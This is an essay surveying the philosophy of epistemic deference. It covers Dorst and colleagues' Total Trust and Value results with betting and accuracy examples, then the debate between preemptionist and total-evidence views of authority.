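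A tipster like this cannot know his own opinion, since if he did, he could work out the winner from it. The example is less strange if the "expert" is the set of credences that someone's evidence supports, which they may well be unsure about. Dorst and colleagues accept that some interpretations of the expert, including perhaps the correct theory of chance, rule such cases out. But they argue that a complete theory of deference should imply that the listener does not defer to the tipster, and New Reflection does not. It constrains what she thinks of the opinions he *would* have if he knew he was the expert, but it barely constrains what she thinks of his actual opinions. They propose that a person who defers must prefer to make any decision using the expert's actual opinions instead of her own, and they formulate a rule about credences, Total Trust, which they prove equivalent to that preference.

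## Deference as preferring another's judgement for one's own decisions

Dorst and colleagues use the term "Value" for this preference for deciding with the expert's probabilities, and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. The person keeps her own aims and takes only the probabilities from the expert.

To state it exactly, let an option be anything a person could choose, with a payoff for each way the world might be. If the expert decides, the person gets whichever option has the highest expected payoff by the expert's probabilities. Let S be the policy of always taking that option, and let E with the subscript π stand for the person's own expectations. Value requires that, for every decision and every option O in it:

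E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O)

The person makes this comparison before she hears the expert's opinion.

Suppose again that Ash and Birch are the only horses in a race, and that a punter gives each a probability of 0.5. This time the expert is whoever is best informed about the race, which is the trainer if Ash is going to win and the vet if Birch is. The trainer gives Ash 0.9, and the vet gives Birch 0.8. (The numbers are from Dorst and colleagues.) Both are modest, since the trainer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the vet is the expert, and the vet thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the trainer is.

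The punter must bet on one of the horses, winning £1 if he is right and losing £1 if he is wrong. If he chooses for himself, his expected winnings are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, whichever horse he picks. If he leaves the bet to the expert, the expert bets on Ash when Ash is going to win and on Birch when Birch is, so the punter's expected winnings are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The expert is also more accurate. The expert's Brier score for the claim that Ash will win is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if Ash wins and (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 if Birch does, so the punter expects it to be 0.025. The punter's own credence scores 0.25 either way.

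He values this expert without satisfying Reflection, because if he supposes that the expert gives Ash 0.9, he becomes certain that Ash will win. His credence of 0.5 also differs from the credence he expects the expert to have, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Some philosophers have proposed equality between these two credences as a weaker substitute for Reflection. It seems to be the wrong substitute, because it holds for the tipster who always favours the loser, whose expected credence is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

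A person who expects to take on opinions that he doesn't value can be certain to lose money. Suppose the punter gives each horse 0.5 on Monday but will share that tipster's probabilities by Tuesday. On Monday a bookmaker offers him a bet that pays £1.90 if Ash wins and costs him 10p if Birch wins, and he accepts. On Tuesday the bookmaker offers him a bet that pays £2 if Birch wins and costs him £2 if Ash wins. If Ash is going to win, he is now 80% confident of Birch, so he accepts and loses 10p overall. If Birch is going to win, he is 80% confident of Ash, so he declines and loses 10p on Monday's bet. Dorst and colleagues prove that, if the offers do not depend on the punter's later credences, a bookmaker can find such a pair exactly when Value fails. A bookmaker who can adjust his prices to those credences can sometimes profit even when Value holds, though Dorst and colleagues doubt that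 such a loss shows irrationality.

### Simple Trust, Trust and Total Trust

Value is awkward to check, because it covers every decision a person could face. In 2020 Dorst looked for a rule that would relate the two sets of credences directly. His first version was Simple Trust:

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

If a listener supposes that the expert is at least 80% confident of rain, he should be at least 80% confident of it himself. The same rule applied to "no rain" implies that if he supposes the expert is at most 30% confident of rain, he should be at most 30% confident of it himself.

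Reflection fails for modest experts because the listener supposes something that the expert doesn't know. This matters less when the listener supposes only that the expert's probability meets a threshold. The trainer is not sure that the best-informed person gives Ash at least 0.9, but she would become more confident of Ash if someone told her so. The punter's confidence also rises above 0.9 when he supposes this, which Simple Trust allows. The tipster fails the test because Ash is certain to lose if he gives Ash at least 0.8.

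*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves an inequality of nearly this form for a reasoner and its own later self. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above p, the reasoner's present probability for that sentence is at least about p. The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because the version with a sharp one is false.

Dorst then extended the rule to conditional probabilities, and called the result Trust:

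π(q | p & P(q | p) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here, for example, the listener supposes that it is windy and that the expert's probability of rain given wind is at least 0.8. Under that supposition, he should be at least 80% confident of rain. Dorst proved that anyone who satisfies Value also satisfies Trust. He proved the converse only for experts whose possible opinions all come from updating the same starting probabilities on different evidence, and conjectured that it held in general.

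Husic and Fitelson, two of his later co-authors, used a computer to find a counterexample with three possibilities. The listener can accept or decline a bet that wins 29 if possibility 1 is actual, loses 3 if possibility 2 is, and loses 13 if possibility 3 is.

| Whose credences | In 1 | In 2 | In 3 | Expected payoff of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listener's | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
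| The expert's, if 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| The expert's, if 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The expert's, if 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The listener satisfies Trust. For example, if he supposes that the expert gives possibility 1 a credence of at least 0.30, he can rule out possibility 2, and his own credence in possibility 1 rises from 0.17 to about 0.39. But the expert would accept the bet in every possibility, and the listener expects to lose 0.26 by accepting, so he would rather decline it himself than let the expert decide.

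Trust misses this because it covers only claims, and the payoff of the bet is a quantity that depends on all three possibilities at once. Total Trust covers quantities as well. A person's estimate of a quantity X is the average of the values it might have, weighted by how likely they think each is. A credence is a special case, since it is one's estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Writing E(X) for the expert's estimate, Total Trust requires, for every quantity X and every number t:

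E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

In the counterexample, the listener is already certain that the expert's estimate of the payoff is at least 0.3. Supposing this doesn't change his own estimate, which stays at −0.26 and so violates the rule.

Dorst and colleagues credit much of their progress to drawing pictures. With three possibilities, any set of credences is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. A threshold for one claim is a straight cut parallel to a side of the triangle, one for a conditional probability is a cut through a corner, and one for an estimate can be any straight cut. In each case, a listener who learns which side of the cut the expert is on must end up on that side too. The counterexample works because a cut that is neither parallel to a side nor through a corner has the listener's credences on one side and all the credences the expert might have on the other.

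Extending the rule to curved cuts would make it too strong. Suppose the expert looked out of the window yesterday and the listener did not. The listener knows that the expert is certain either that it rained or that it didn't, but he can defer to her completely and still not know whether it rained.

### Why the rule and the preference are equivalent

One half of the proof that Total Trust is equivalent to Value shows that whenever Total Trust fails, there is a decision the listener would rather make himself. Suppose the listener expects the contents of a box to be worth only £8 if the expert values them at £10 or more, and suppose that any estimate of hers below £10 is also below £9. He can have either the box or £9 in cash. If the expert decides for him, he gets the box when her estimate is £10 or more, in which case he expects it to be worth £8, and otherwise he gets £9. He would do better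 to take the cash without consulting her. When the expert has only finitely many possible estimates, there is always a cash sum just below the threshold (here £10) that works in this way.

The other half is simplest to show with two options, X and Y. Ignoring ties, the expert picks X when her estimate of X minus Y is above zero. By Total Trust, if the listener supposes that she picks X, his estimate of X minus Y is at least zero, so he expects X to do at least as well as Y. The same reasoning applies if she picks Y. He therefore expects her choice to do at least as well as taking X whatever she picks, or taking Y whatever she picks.

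With more options, the expert's choice reveals several comparisons at once, and the proof has to use her own uncertainty about what "the expert" would choose. If the policy S of following her were worse than some fixed option, there would be an option that she expects to beat S by at least some positive amount in exactly the cases where she chooses it. But in those cases S is that option, so the real advantage is zero. If the listener supposes that she estimates the advantage to be at least that positive amount, his own estimate is still zero, so Total Trust fails.

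### Good decisions and expected accuracy

The listener might naturally explain his preference by saying that he expects the expert to be closer to the truth. If he satisfies Value, he can expect this, because choosing credences, with accuracy as the payoff, is itself a decision. The standard measures of accuracy, including the Brier score, are strictly proper, which means that anyone expects their own credences to score better than any other particular set. The expert would therefore choose her own credences, and a listener who satisfies Value must expect them to be at least as accurate as his.

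The converse depends on which measures of accuracy count. Levinstein showed in 2019 that expecting an expert's credences in claims to be at least as accurate as one's own, on every standard measure, is equivalent to Simple Trust. Simple Trust is too weak for Value, as the three-possibility bet shows. In 2020, Campbell-Moore extended the standard treatment from credences to estimates of quantities. Dorst and colleagues used this to prove that a person totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than hers on every strictly proper measure, unless she is sure the two estimates are the same.

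The word "every" is essential. If inaccuracy is the squared distance between an estimate and the true payoff, the listener in the table expects the expert's inaccuracy on the bet to be about 139 and his own to be about 194. He therefore expects her to be much more accurate about the bet, even though he doesn't want her to accept it. Dorst and colleagues therefore construct another strictly proper measure, which gives most weight to whether an estimate is on the right side of zero, where the decision changes from declining a bet to accepting it. On this measure the expert's expected inaccuracy is 1.107, which is higher than the listener's 1.082.

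Some philosophers have argued that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, the equivalence fails. Dorst and colleagues give a case in which a person expects an expert's Brier score to be at least as good as her own on every claim, yet would be only 80% confident of something on the supposition that the expert was 90% confident of it. Because expected accuracy is such a natural explanation of the preference, they see a reason to allow many measures. Perhaps people may choose how to value accuracy, or can't be sure which measure is right, or there is no fact about which is right. This argument has some force, but a defender of the Brier score could reply that greater overall accuracy need not bring better results on each particular bet.

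The equivalence is less surprising given the more direct proof in Molinari's (2023) *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*. The proof uses a kind of accuracy measure, due to Jason Konek, that scores a set of credences by the mistakes it would lead to over all possible gambles. The mistakes are accepting a gamble that loses and refusing one that wins, and each counts in proportion to the money involved. Accuracy measured this way is already close to a record of how well one bets. Measures of this kind differ in how much weight they give to different gambles. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for some range of similar gambles, so one can choose a measure that concentrates on them. By that measure, the listener expects to be more accurate than the expert.

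### What an expert has to be like

Whether a listener can value an expert depends partly on the structure of the expert's opinions. Dorst and colleagues prove that a listener values an expert if and only if two conditions hold. First, the listener's credences must be a weighted average of the credences he thinks the expert might have. Second, each set of credences that the expert might have must be "modestly informed", meaning that it is a weighted average of the credences its owner would have if she learned that she was the expert and the credences of the other people she thinks might be the expert.

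The trainer satisfies the second condition. If someone told her that she was the best-informed person, her credence in Ash would rise to 1. The vet's is 0.2. Her actual credence of 0.9 is an average of the two, with weight 7/8 on the 1 and 1/8 on the 0.2. The tipster who always favours the loser fails the condition. When Ash is going to win, he gives Ash 0.2. He would give Ash 1 if he knew that these were his probabilities, and the only other opinion he might have gives Ash 0.8, so his 0.2 cannot be an average of the two.

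An expert can fail in a much less obvious way. Suppose there are three possibilities, and the expert always gives the actual one a probability of 1/2. If 1 is actual, she divides the rest equally between 2 and 3, and if 3 is actual, she divides it equally between 1 and 2. If 2 is actual, she gives 5/16 to 1 and 3/16 to 3. A listener who gives each possibility 1/3 values this expert. But nobody could value her if, when 2 is actual, she gave 6/16 to 1 and 2/16 to 3.

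The reason is how the expert would treat a bet that pays 5 if 1 is actual, −1 if 2 is, and −10 if 3 is. With the altered figures, she expects to gain 0.125 from it when 2 is actual, and to lose otherwise. She therefore accepts the bet only when 2 is actual, and then it loses 1. So an expert who always favours the truth over every alternative may still make bad decisions about one's bets.

Dorst and colleagues also apply the condition to people who reason about the same question, get different answers, and start to doubt themselves. A person's hunch is what she would think if she knew she had reasoned well, and her considered opinion is what she thinks after taking the others into account. The theorem allows the considered opinion of whoever reasoned well to match her hunch, match what everyone else now thinks, or fall anywhere in between, so it doesn't settle how much self-doubt is right.

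Deference in this sense does rule out some kinds of self-doubt in the expert. If an expert is certain of a claim, for instance, she must also be certain that the expert, whoever that is, is certain of it. Anyone who thinks people should defer to objective chances, or to what their evidence supports, therefore has to explain why chances or evidence would have this feature.

### Deferring about some questions only

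So far the listener has deferred to the expert on every decision, which people rarely do with a real adviser. A local version of Total Trust applies the rule only to particular quantities and also requires the corresponding upper bound, that the listener's estimate be at most t on the supposition that the expert's is at most t. Under this version, a listener can totally trust a forecaster about rain without satisfying Reflection about rain, even if the forecaster has no doubts about her own expertise.

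*Local Trust*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong in a series based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, illustrates this with a forecaster called Alice. A listener has a credence of 0.4 in rain and thinks of her forecasts as follows.

| Alice's credence in rain | How likely she is to have it | The listener's credence in rain if she has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.70 |
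| 0.25 | 2/5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

If he learns only that Alice's credence is at least 0.75, his own becomes 0.75, because this covers both the days when she is slightly overconfident and the days when she is rightly certain. His credence also meets each of the other thresholds when he learns that hers does. But if he learns that her credence is exactly 0.75, his own is 0.70, which violates Reflection.

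A bet shows that he does better with Alice's probabilities than with his own, and better still if he can correct hers. Suppose he can win £27 if it rains but will lose £73 if it stays dry. On his own he would decline the bet and gain nothing. If he lets Alice decide, she accepts when her credence is 0.75 or 1, and he expects to gain 80p. If he can hear her forecast and then decide for himself, he adjusts her 0.75 downward, accepts only when she is certain of rain, and expects to gain £1.80.

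Under Reflection, Alice's forecast would screen off the listener's own view, so his view would add nothing once he knew hers. Under local Total Trust, it can still add something. A reader commented that the listener seems to be more of an expert on Alice's calibration than Alice is. The reply was that she is an expert on rain, but not necessarily on the quality of her own judgement. Someone can even think a forecaster is hugely underconfident, for instance because it always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%, and still prefer her probabilities to their own 50%. *Local Trust* compares this to a patient who combines a doctor's 70% with what he knows of his medical history. That case seems different, because the patient has evidence about his illness that the doctor may lack, while the listener knows only how Alice tends to err.

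The example involves only rain and Alice's forecasts, but it shows a limit of local deference because people can bet on both together. Suppose the £27 bet is called off unless Alice's credence in rain is exactly 0.75. She would accept it, but the listener, who thinks rain only 70% likely in that case, would rather decline because he would expect to lose £3 whenever the bet went ahead. Local Total Trust about rain doesn't cover this bet, because its payoff depends on her forecast as well as on the weather. Global Total Trust does cover it, and if the expert has no self-doubt, deferring to her on such bets requires the listener to satisfy Reflection.

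The local theory is less complete than the global one. The equivalence with expected accuracy carries over to the local theory because it holds for single quantities. For decisions, Dorst and colleagues proved only that someone who would leave every decision about a question to an expert must totally trust her about that question. They conjectured the converse.

### Finite possibilities and shared aims

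These theorems and Molinari's proof all assume that there are finitely many possibilities. This matters little for a forecast in whole percentages or whole millimetres of rain, but more for theories of objective chance, where the possibilities may include every point at which a particle could land.

Value also compares one expert with oneself, and comparing experts with each other is harder. In his post *Meaning and Agency*, Abram Demski suggested ranking advisers by whose choice a person would still follow after hearing both, and he expected the ranking to be consistent. A reader gave a counterexample. Yan peeks at a hidden coin and misreports it 25% of the time. Zoe also peeks, but misreports it 1% of the time. Max reports only whether Zoe has got it wrong. Someone guessing the coin should follow Yan over Max, who tells her nothing about it directly, and Zoe over Yan. But she shouldn't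 always follow Zoe over Max, because he sometimes tells her that Zoe is wrong.

The assumption about aims is the most important one in practice. The theory evaluates the expert's probabilities by the listener's own payoffs, but people usually hand over decisions to someone with payoffs of her own. Suppose the person who knows most about the race also owns a share in the bookmaker's business. Her probabilities are as good as before, and the punter still satisfies Value with respect to them. But if he lets *her* place the bet, she may put his money on the horse she expects to lose, which would reduce his expected winnings from 1 to −1.

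Demski separates probabilities from aims by making endorsement relative to an aim. Alice endorses Bob's choice as serving an aim if she would copy that choice on learning it, were she pursuing that aim. She might endorse a burglar's choice of window in this sense without wanting him to climb through it. A comment on the post suggests using Total Trust instead, but adds that this amounts to a willingness to outsource every decision only if Alice is certain that Bob shares her basic preferences. If she isn't certain, she can still ask for Bob's probabilities and make the decision herself, provided he has no motive to misreport them.

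## The case for replacing one's own reasons with the authority's view

A listener who lets Alice decide about rain can still do a little better by correcting her forecasts. Preemptionists hold that people should not correct an authority in this way. Once a person learns what an authority believes, he should believe it too, and his only reason should be that the authority believes it. On this view, if a doctor tells a patient that his rash is an allergy, the patient should set aside any photographs he found online, whether they made the rash look like ringworm or like an allergy.

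Jäger lists Joseph Raz, Arnon Keren, Linda Zagzebski, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann among the defenders of this view. Their claim is about what the patient may rationally use in deciding what to believe, so he doesn't have to forget the photographs.

### From orders to beliefs

Raz, a legal philosopher, developed the idea for commands. Suppose a harbour master considers the wind, the tide and the value of a day's fishing, and orders the boats to stay in. If a skipper treats her order as one more reason to stay in and weighs everything again, he counts the wind and the tide twice, once directly and once through her order. On Raz's account, the order should replace those reasons in his thinking. She has this authority over him if he will more often do what he has reason to do by obeying her than by deciding for himself.

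Zagzebski transferred this account from action to belief in four theses. Applied to the patient and his doctor, they are roughly as follows.

- Content-independence: his reason to believe the doctor does not depend on what she believes. If she had thought the rash was ringworm, he would have had the same reason to believe that.
- Preemption: her belief gives him a reason that replaces his other reasons on the matter. He does not add it to them.
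- Dependency: her belief has authority for him only if she formed it in a way that he would conscientiously think worth copying.
- Justification: what justifies her authority is his conscientious judgement that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing what she does than by working it out himself.

Zagzebski uses "conscientiously" to mean using one's faculties as well as one can to get at the truth. The dependency and justification theses give the conditions for being an authority, and the other two theses describe what sort of reason an authority's beliefs provide. A critic can accept that the doctor is an authority in this sense but still deny preemption, by treating her opinion as very strong evidence.

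Jäger reports that McMyler and Dormandy think Zagzebski's account is less like Raz's than she suggests. One difference is that an order can be useful even when it is slightly mistaken, because it gets all the boats to do the same thing. The patient's belief about his rash does not have to fit in with anyone else's, so the case for preemption in belief has to rest mainly on accuracy.

### The track record argument

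Raz also gave the best-known argument from accuracy. Suppose an authority is right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and you are right about 70%. If you always follow her, you will be right 90% of the time. If you instead rely on your own judgment in a fifth of cases, and pick those cases no better than at random, you will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. The more often you do this, the closer your accuracy gets to 70%.

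In practice people overrule an authority only when they disagree with her, which makes random exceptions more harmful. If your mistakes are independent of hers, in 100 questions you can expect both of you to be right on 63, only the authority on 27, only you on 7, and neither on 3. You disagree on 34, and she is right on 27 of those. If you overrule her on a random half of the disagreements, you lose 13.5 right answers and gain 3.5, so your score falls from 90% to 80%.

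The argument assumes that you can't pick the exceptions well. If you overrule the authority on only ten questions, including six of the seven on which you are right and she is wrong, you gain six right answers and lose four, and your score rises to 92%. On yes-or-no questions, overruling her raises your score whenever you are right in more than half of the cases you choose. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, has suggested deferring except when one is certain that the authority is wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time when they feel certain, though many people feel certain when they are wrong.

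A preemptionist can reply that if you can reliably spot the authority's mistakes on certain questions, you are better placed than she is to answer them, so she is not an authority for you there. This reply is consistent, but it makes preemption harder to apply. Before setting your own reasons aside, you would have to know that you aren't better placed on the question at hand, and often your only evidence about that is what you think about the question itself.

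The argument also concerns only which side to take, not how confident to be. With the figures above, the authority is right on 63 of the 66 questions where you agree with her, or 95%, and on 79% of those where you don't. If you ignore your own opinion and always give her answer a credence of 0.9, your average Brier score will be 0.09. Using 0.95 and 0.79 instead improves it to about 0.084. The gain is small, but it shows that the opinion of someone less reliable can still be worth consulting. Keren, though a preemptionist, made a related point against the argument: a layperson can make fewer errors than the expert by suspending judgement in some of the cases where they disagree. Doing so in all 34 would leave you with three false beliefs instead of ten, but you would also lose 27 true ones.

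These gains depend on your mistakes being at least partly independent of the authority's. If she has already considered all your evidence and understood it better, your opinion may add no information to hers. Defenders of preemption need to show that this is usually the case.

### Keren on trust

Keren wrote in 2007 that an authority gives people a reason to disregard other relevant evidence. This is a second-order reason, meaning a reason about how to treat their other reasons. He later connected this with the nature of trust. Suppose a woman lends her brother her car but hides a tracking device in it. She relies on him to some extent, but she doesn't really trust him with the car, because she has taken a precaution against his letting her down. Checking what someone tells you against your own evidence is also a precaution. On Keren's account, to trust someone is to see a reason not to take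 such precautions, so a hearer who trusts an expert stops weighing the expert's word against other evidence.

This explains why a doctor might feel slighted, much as Hinchman's speaker did, by a patient who looks up everything she says. It explains less well what the patient should believe. He could decline to trust her in this sense and still think she is almost certainly right. And if he merely overheard her opinion, he would have nearly as good a reason to adopt it, as Evelyn did when she overheard that the ice-cream shop was open.

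### Constantin and Grundmann on defeat

Constantin and Grundmann treat preemption as a case of undercutting defeat. Their account does not depend on anyone being told anything. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence does not support a claim, whereas a rebutting defeater, or ordinary counter-evidence, is a reason to think the claim false. Suppose Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a colleague tells him that they are under a red light. He can no longer rely on how they look, though she has given him no reason to think they are some other colour.

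An authority's belief is supposed to give the layperson both a good reason to adopt it and a reason to think that it comes from a better evaluation of her own evidence than she could manage. So she should stop relying directly on that evidence.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, sets out the argument with a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that any two events either are simultaneous or are not. Everyday experience tells her otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and was better at working out what it showed. Suppose his credence is 0.95, and Sara's falls to 0.9 when she adds her own experience to his opinion. The difference must come from counting her experience twice, using something irrelevant, or weighing it badly. In general:

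1. If a layperson adds evidence that the expert has already considered to the expert's opinion, her credence will differ from the expert's.
2. If it differs in these circumstances, it is most likely irrational.
3. So adding that evidence will most likely lead to an irrational credence.

Grundmann attaches three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside her field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. He uses the first condition to explain why a philosopher should not simply defer to a slightly more reliable colleague. Philosophers who disagree usually have arguments and insights they haven't fully shared.

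One objection is that someone who already agrees with the expert can keep her own reasons without double counting, as long as she doesn't add them to the expert's opinion. Grundmann replies that relying on the expert is still safer, because the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck.

The first premise is the weak point. If Sara knows that Einstein has already taken everyday experience into account, she can consider all her evidence, including that fact, and still end up at 0.95. Her experience gets no further weight because his opinion screens it off. Someone who holds the total evidence view, on which an authority's belief is strong evidence to weigh with the rest, can therefore agree with Grundmann about what Sara should believe in this case. The two views differ more clearly when an authority says something that seems absurd.

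### Four thousand pills

Suppose a doctor whose advice has always been sensible tells her patient to take 4,000 pills a day for the rest of his life. (In Grundmann's version it is 4,000 an hour.) It seems obvious that he should not believe her. But if her opinion replaces all his own reasons, he seems to have no reason left to reject it.

Zagzebski, who raised the case, answers that the patient can withdraw his judgement that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann thinks this answer fails if the patient's only ground is that the prescription strikes him as medically absurd. Preempted reasons have no weight, so they can't overturn the opinion that preempted them. Similarly, the widgets' looking red to Fred can't show that his colleague was wrong about the light, no matter how many look red or how vividly.

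Grundmann himself replies that an expert preempts only reasons within her domain, and he defines domains by their methods rather than the objects they study. An astronomer can predict a comet's return better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing that it has arrived. A doctor with a brain scan can't overrule a patient who feels that he is in pain, because her method is no better than his. Laypeople can also use three kinds of evidence from outside the expert's domain.

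Laypeople may know that other authorities disagree. A patient told to take 4,000 pills a day can infer that his doctor is in a minority, because he would probably have heard if doctors commonly prescribed that many. Laypeople may also notice errors of logic, such as a contradiction in a book by an eminent biologist, or see that a claim conflicts with another field. If a forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes in the Rhineland, a listener who knows no meteorology can still point out that potatoes grow underground, where a tornado is unlikely to pick them up.

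Grundmann considers eight outrageous claims and concludes that laypeople can reject six of them in this way. The other two are the doctor's claim about the pills and a pastor's claim, made to an isolated community with no access to other experts, that women are morally inferior to men. He accepts that it could therefore be rational to believe the doctor and even to follow her prescription. With so much at stake, the patient might need a second opinion, but Grundmann points out that the same would be true of an ordinary prescription.

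He makes this easier to accept by noting that some outrageous claims are true. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly round the equator, it will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people guess a gap close to zero. Such cases show that a claim can seem absurd and still be true, but its seeming absurd may still be evidence against it. People can also check the rope claim themselves by dividing 12 by 2π.

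### Whether the reply saves preemption

The comparison with Fred does not seem to fit the pills. The widgets would look red whether they were red or only lit that way, so their appearance can't help Fred tell whether his colleague was right. But a prescription for 4,000 pills a day is much more likely to come from a doctor who is drunk or has mistyped the dose than from one who is thinking clearly, so it is evidence that something has gone wrong with her. Elga's forecaster likewise gives evidence of madness when she predicts a rain of eggplants. The patient needs some idea of the normal dose to recognize this, and that is medical knowledge. Grundmann would let him use it only as knowledge of what other doctors prescribe.

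The allowance for other people's opinions is also larger than it looks. Grundmann says that if 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, independently agree on a sum, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each is right 51% of the time on a yes-or-no question, 55 who agree would be enough. When one of those 55 decides what to believe, she may count the other 54 answers but apparently not her own, although it is just as reliable. If she may count her own answer as one more person's opinion, then the expert's view has not fully replaced hers.

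Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, raises a similar problem. Fiona has a sore foot. A talented medical intern and an expert doctor independently examine the same test results, and both tell her that she has Condition A. Leonard thinks she should be slightly more confident than if she had seen only the doctor, and slightly less confident if the intern had said Condition B. But if the doctor's opinion preempts the intern's, what the intern said makes no difference.

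Leonard considers a version of preemption that discards only the evidence against the authority's view, but it still gives the wrong result when the intern disagrees with the doctor. Treating the intern as a lesser authority doesn't help if Fiona is also an intern, since they are then equals. A preemptionist could reply that the doctor in these cases has heard the intern's diagnosis before she gives her own. If the intern's diagnosis deserves any weight, it should already have affected the doctor's confidence, and Fiona can adopt that level of confidence. This is a good reply when doctors report their credences and give their interns due weight, but it is less useful when the doctor just says "Condition A" without saying how confident she is.

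Grundmann saves a narrower thesis but gives up the one Zagzebski stated. It is still plausible that laypeople should not reuse evidence that an expert has already assessed better than they can. But his version lets them use much else, and it seems to give the wrong answer in the case of the isolated community, where the patient has to take the pills seriously because he has never met another doctor.

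Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, explains preemption through higher-order defeat, in which evidence about how well one can judge a matter undermines one's judgement of it. He answers ten common challenges and argues that laypeople can still scrutinise experts rationally. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) separates authority from expertise, on the ground that a person's authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about it is. It also finds a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and then believing them on their authority.

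Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, examines what would follow from rejecting preemption, and whether people might still have duties towards those who know better. He looks for duties that respect the ordinary rules of evidence and take account of the risk that authorities will abuse their position. A duty to find out what one's doctor thinks, and not to dismiss it merely because it is unwelcome, would seem to qualify, and a patient could fulfil it while still using what he knows.

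## The case for weighing the authority's view with one's own evidence

A patient follows the total evidence view when he treats his doctor's opinion as strong evidence and weighs it with everything else he knows. If she tells him that his rash is an allergy, but photographs he found online suggest ringworm, he still counts the photographs as evidence. He will usually end up agreeing with her because her opinion outweighs them.

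### Experts as advisers

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey treats experts as advisers who guide people by giving them evidence, rather than as authorities whose word replaces the listener's own reasons. Her clearest example is the expert witness. The two sides in a trial often call experts who disagree, and the jurors have to weigh what they hear. They would have little to do if an expert's word replaced their own reasons. Hospitals similarly employ ethics consultants to help patients and families think through decisions that remain theirs.

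An adviser should also be able to explain herself. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist, Matilda, is away when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, which Matilda then reports to the patient. Lackey thinks Matilda may well know the diagnosis but shouldn't flatly assert it, because she could not answer the patient's questions. If the patient needs only an authority's word, it is hard to say what Matilda did wrong. A preemptionist could answer that she failed in her duties to the patient, which is separate from whether he should believe her.

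One objection is that some listeners know too little to weigh an expert's view against their own evidence. A juror who has never heard of gunshot residue can't assess what a forensic scientist says about it, so he seems to have no choice but to defer blindly. Lackey replies that he may still have plenty of evidence about the scientist. The scientist's word may even be nearly all the evidence he has about the residue, in which case weighing his evidence will lead him to believe her.

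Lackey gives a similar answer to experiments that Zagzebski cites in support of preemption. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subjects have to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. Lackey points out that people would do as well as the rats if they gave the better option enough weight to outweigh their other reasons every time. They would not have to discard those reasons, and neither would people who always follow an authority.

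### How much weight

Defenders of the total evidence view disagree about how to weigh the evidence. In *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, Dougherty (2014) thinks it is as easy as working out a student's final grade. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.9 and the credence of Maria, an expert, is 0.8. If her opinion should count twice as much as yours, your new credence is (0.9 + 2 × 0.8) / 3 = 0.833. If it should count only 10% more, your new credence is (0.9 + 1.1 × 0.8) / 2.1 = 0.848.

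Dougherty prefers weighing the authority's view with one's own evidence to preemption because expertise comes in degrees. Zagzebski says that a small advantage is unlikely to make someone an authority, so under preemption people would have to rely on their own reasoning until the other person's advantage was large enough, and then abandon it all at once. Dougherty would give his own reasoning no weight only if he were certain that it was hopeless, and he doesn't think anyone should be certain of anything. He suspects that preemption seems attractive because people confuse it with a practical decision. Someone who learns that a friend has already studied a question may sensibly decide not to spend a week on it, but then they have no reasons of their own to set aside.

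Averaging does not always fit Dougherty's own examples. In one, he sees grocery bags on the floor and concludes that Jim has been to the market, then becomes more confident when Jill tells him so too. But if the bags had already made him 0.9 confident and Jill is also 0.9 confident, every average of the two is 0.9, so averaging would not raise his confidence.

Dormandy's version treats evidence for and against the authority's view differently. For example, a hiker might hear from a botanist that the purple flowers in an alpine meadow are gentians, and what she has read about alpine flowers might support this. As Jäger reports the argument, her reading and the botanist's word together can support her belief better than the botanist's word alone. Her belief is also more secure, because she still has what she read if the botanist turns out to be a fraud. Dormandy thinks that evidence against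 the botanist's view loses all its force, since a real authority will have taken it into account and reached that view in spite of it.

This asymmetry cannot hold in general. Suppose the botanist's word has brought the hiker's credence to 0.9, and she is about to open her field guide. Her current credence must equal the credence she expects, on average, to have after reading it. If some of what she might read would raise her credence, something else she might read must lower it.

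Jäger is less opposed to preemption than Lackey is. He allows that it may be appropriate for someone who is completely clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable, but denies that preemption is part of what authority is. He also puts more weight on understanding, because a good teacher usually wants her pupils to see which of their own reasons were good.

### Corrupt communities and blind trust

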